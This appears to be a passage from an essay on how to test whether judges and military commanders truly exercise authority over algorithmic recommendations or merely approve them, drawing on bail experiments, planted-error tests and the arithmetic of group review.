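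| Outcome | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when it recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when it recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation raised agreement with it by about 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, because the judge imposed it more often when the algorithm recommended it and apparently less often when it did not. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate could easily have concluded that the algorithm had no influence.

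Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. As with other bail data, some outcomes were missing, so they could not calculate the judge's error rate. But random assignment made the two groups comparable, which let them estimate how much the error rate differed with and without the recommendation.

### The commander who rightly agrees

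The Dane County figures also show why agreement is a poor measure of influence. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases in which the judge saw it, but about 70 percent would have matched anyway. A commander who always agrees with the machine may also have reached the same view independently, and the approval log would not distinguish that commander from one who approves without thinking.

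Suppose a machine's recommendations are right 95 percent of the time. A careful commander catches four in five of the errors and never rejects a good recommendation, and therefore approves 96 percent of all recommendations. A second commander approves everything. If an investigator initially considers either commander equally likely to have made a series of decisions, 20 approvals in a row make the second only about 2.3 times as likely as the first. If the investigator knows that three recommendations were wrong and the commander approved all three, the second becomes 125 times as likely as the first. So cases in which the machine is wrong are far more informative, and an investigator can create them by planting errors.

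Giving commanders information the machine lacks can help distinguish those who decide from those who ratify, even when the machine has made no mistake with its own data. In a simulator, an examiner could telephone a random half of the commanders to say that a friendly patrol has just entered the target street, without telling the software. If 85 percent of those commanders refused the strike and only 3 percent of the others did, the private information raised the refusal rate by 82 percentage points, even though the commanders might have agreed with the machine in every ordinary case.

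Withholding the recommendation is less useful for this purpose. A commander who chooses the right plan without the machine can assess the case, but may stop doing so once a recommendation appears.

Commanders may also choose not to use their authority. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. Such a boss might approve a minor proposal even though she knew a better one, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Testing her only on minor cases would underestimate her influence, so the test needs some cases where a mistake would be serious.

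Baum and Laux argue that people who watch a process and rightly leave it alone make no causal difference to its output, but would have responded differently to a faulty one. A measure of effective authority should therefore include the outcomes a commander would have changed, as well as the ones he or she did change.

### What the experiments miss

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task is unlike real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. But an examiner can't send random recommendations to officers who are approving real strikes. Withholding recommendations is less dangerous, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that it is feasible where a human must make the final decision anyway. A headquarters could hide the software's label on one in ten nominations and have officers judge those from the imagery, although this would take longer.

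Officers who have used a system for a year are not a clean comparison group, even when they can't see its advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. Comparing these officers with others who have never used the system would help. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people encounter an algorithm many times.

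Sometimes the machine also provides part of what the person sees. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks the boundaries between tissues. They call this hybrid intelligence, because the surgeon could not form the same judgment without the display. Switching off the display would show that the surgeon depends on it, but not that the surgeon had stopped judging while it was on. The same could be true of a commander who knows the battlefield mainly through a fused map.

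Group decisions make each person's influence look small. Suppose three officers check every nomination, any of them can stop it, and each independently catches 80 percent of errors. Together they catch 99.2 percent. Any two would still catch 96 percent, so removing one officer at a time would lower the rate by only 3.2 points, while removing all three would let every error through. The examiner therefore has to test removing groups of officers as well as individuals. Officers may also check less carefully when they know that others will check too. Aghion and Tirole expect similar free-riding when several bosses share the benefit of a project.

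An experiment that changes only the last step can't detect earlier framing. In the exercise, the software produced both plans and the examiner varied only which one it recommended. If the software had discarded a plan C that 60 percent of the approvers would have chosen, that omission would have changed more choices than the recommendation did, but the exercise would not have detected it. The examiner should also vary the list of options and the score threshold. Testing two versions each of the recommendation, the evidence, the list and the threshold requires 16 combinations, so a small headquarters may have to test only the factors it most suspects of influencing choices.

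A commander can also influence the earlier steps without touching a control. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of overruled proposals can mislead, because people don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. If analysts know that a commander always refuses strikes near mosques, they may stop nominating targets there. The commander would then have a low override rate despite having considerable influence. To measure that influence, an examiner would have to tell the analysts that a different commander was on duty and see whether their nominations changed.
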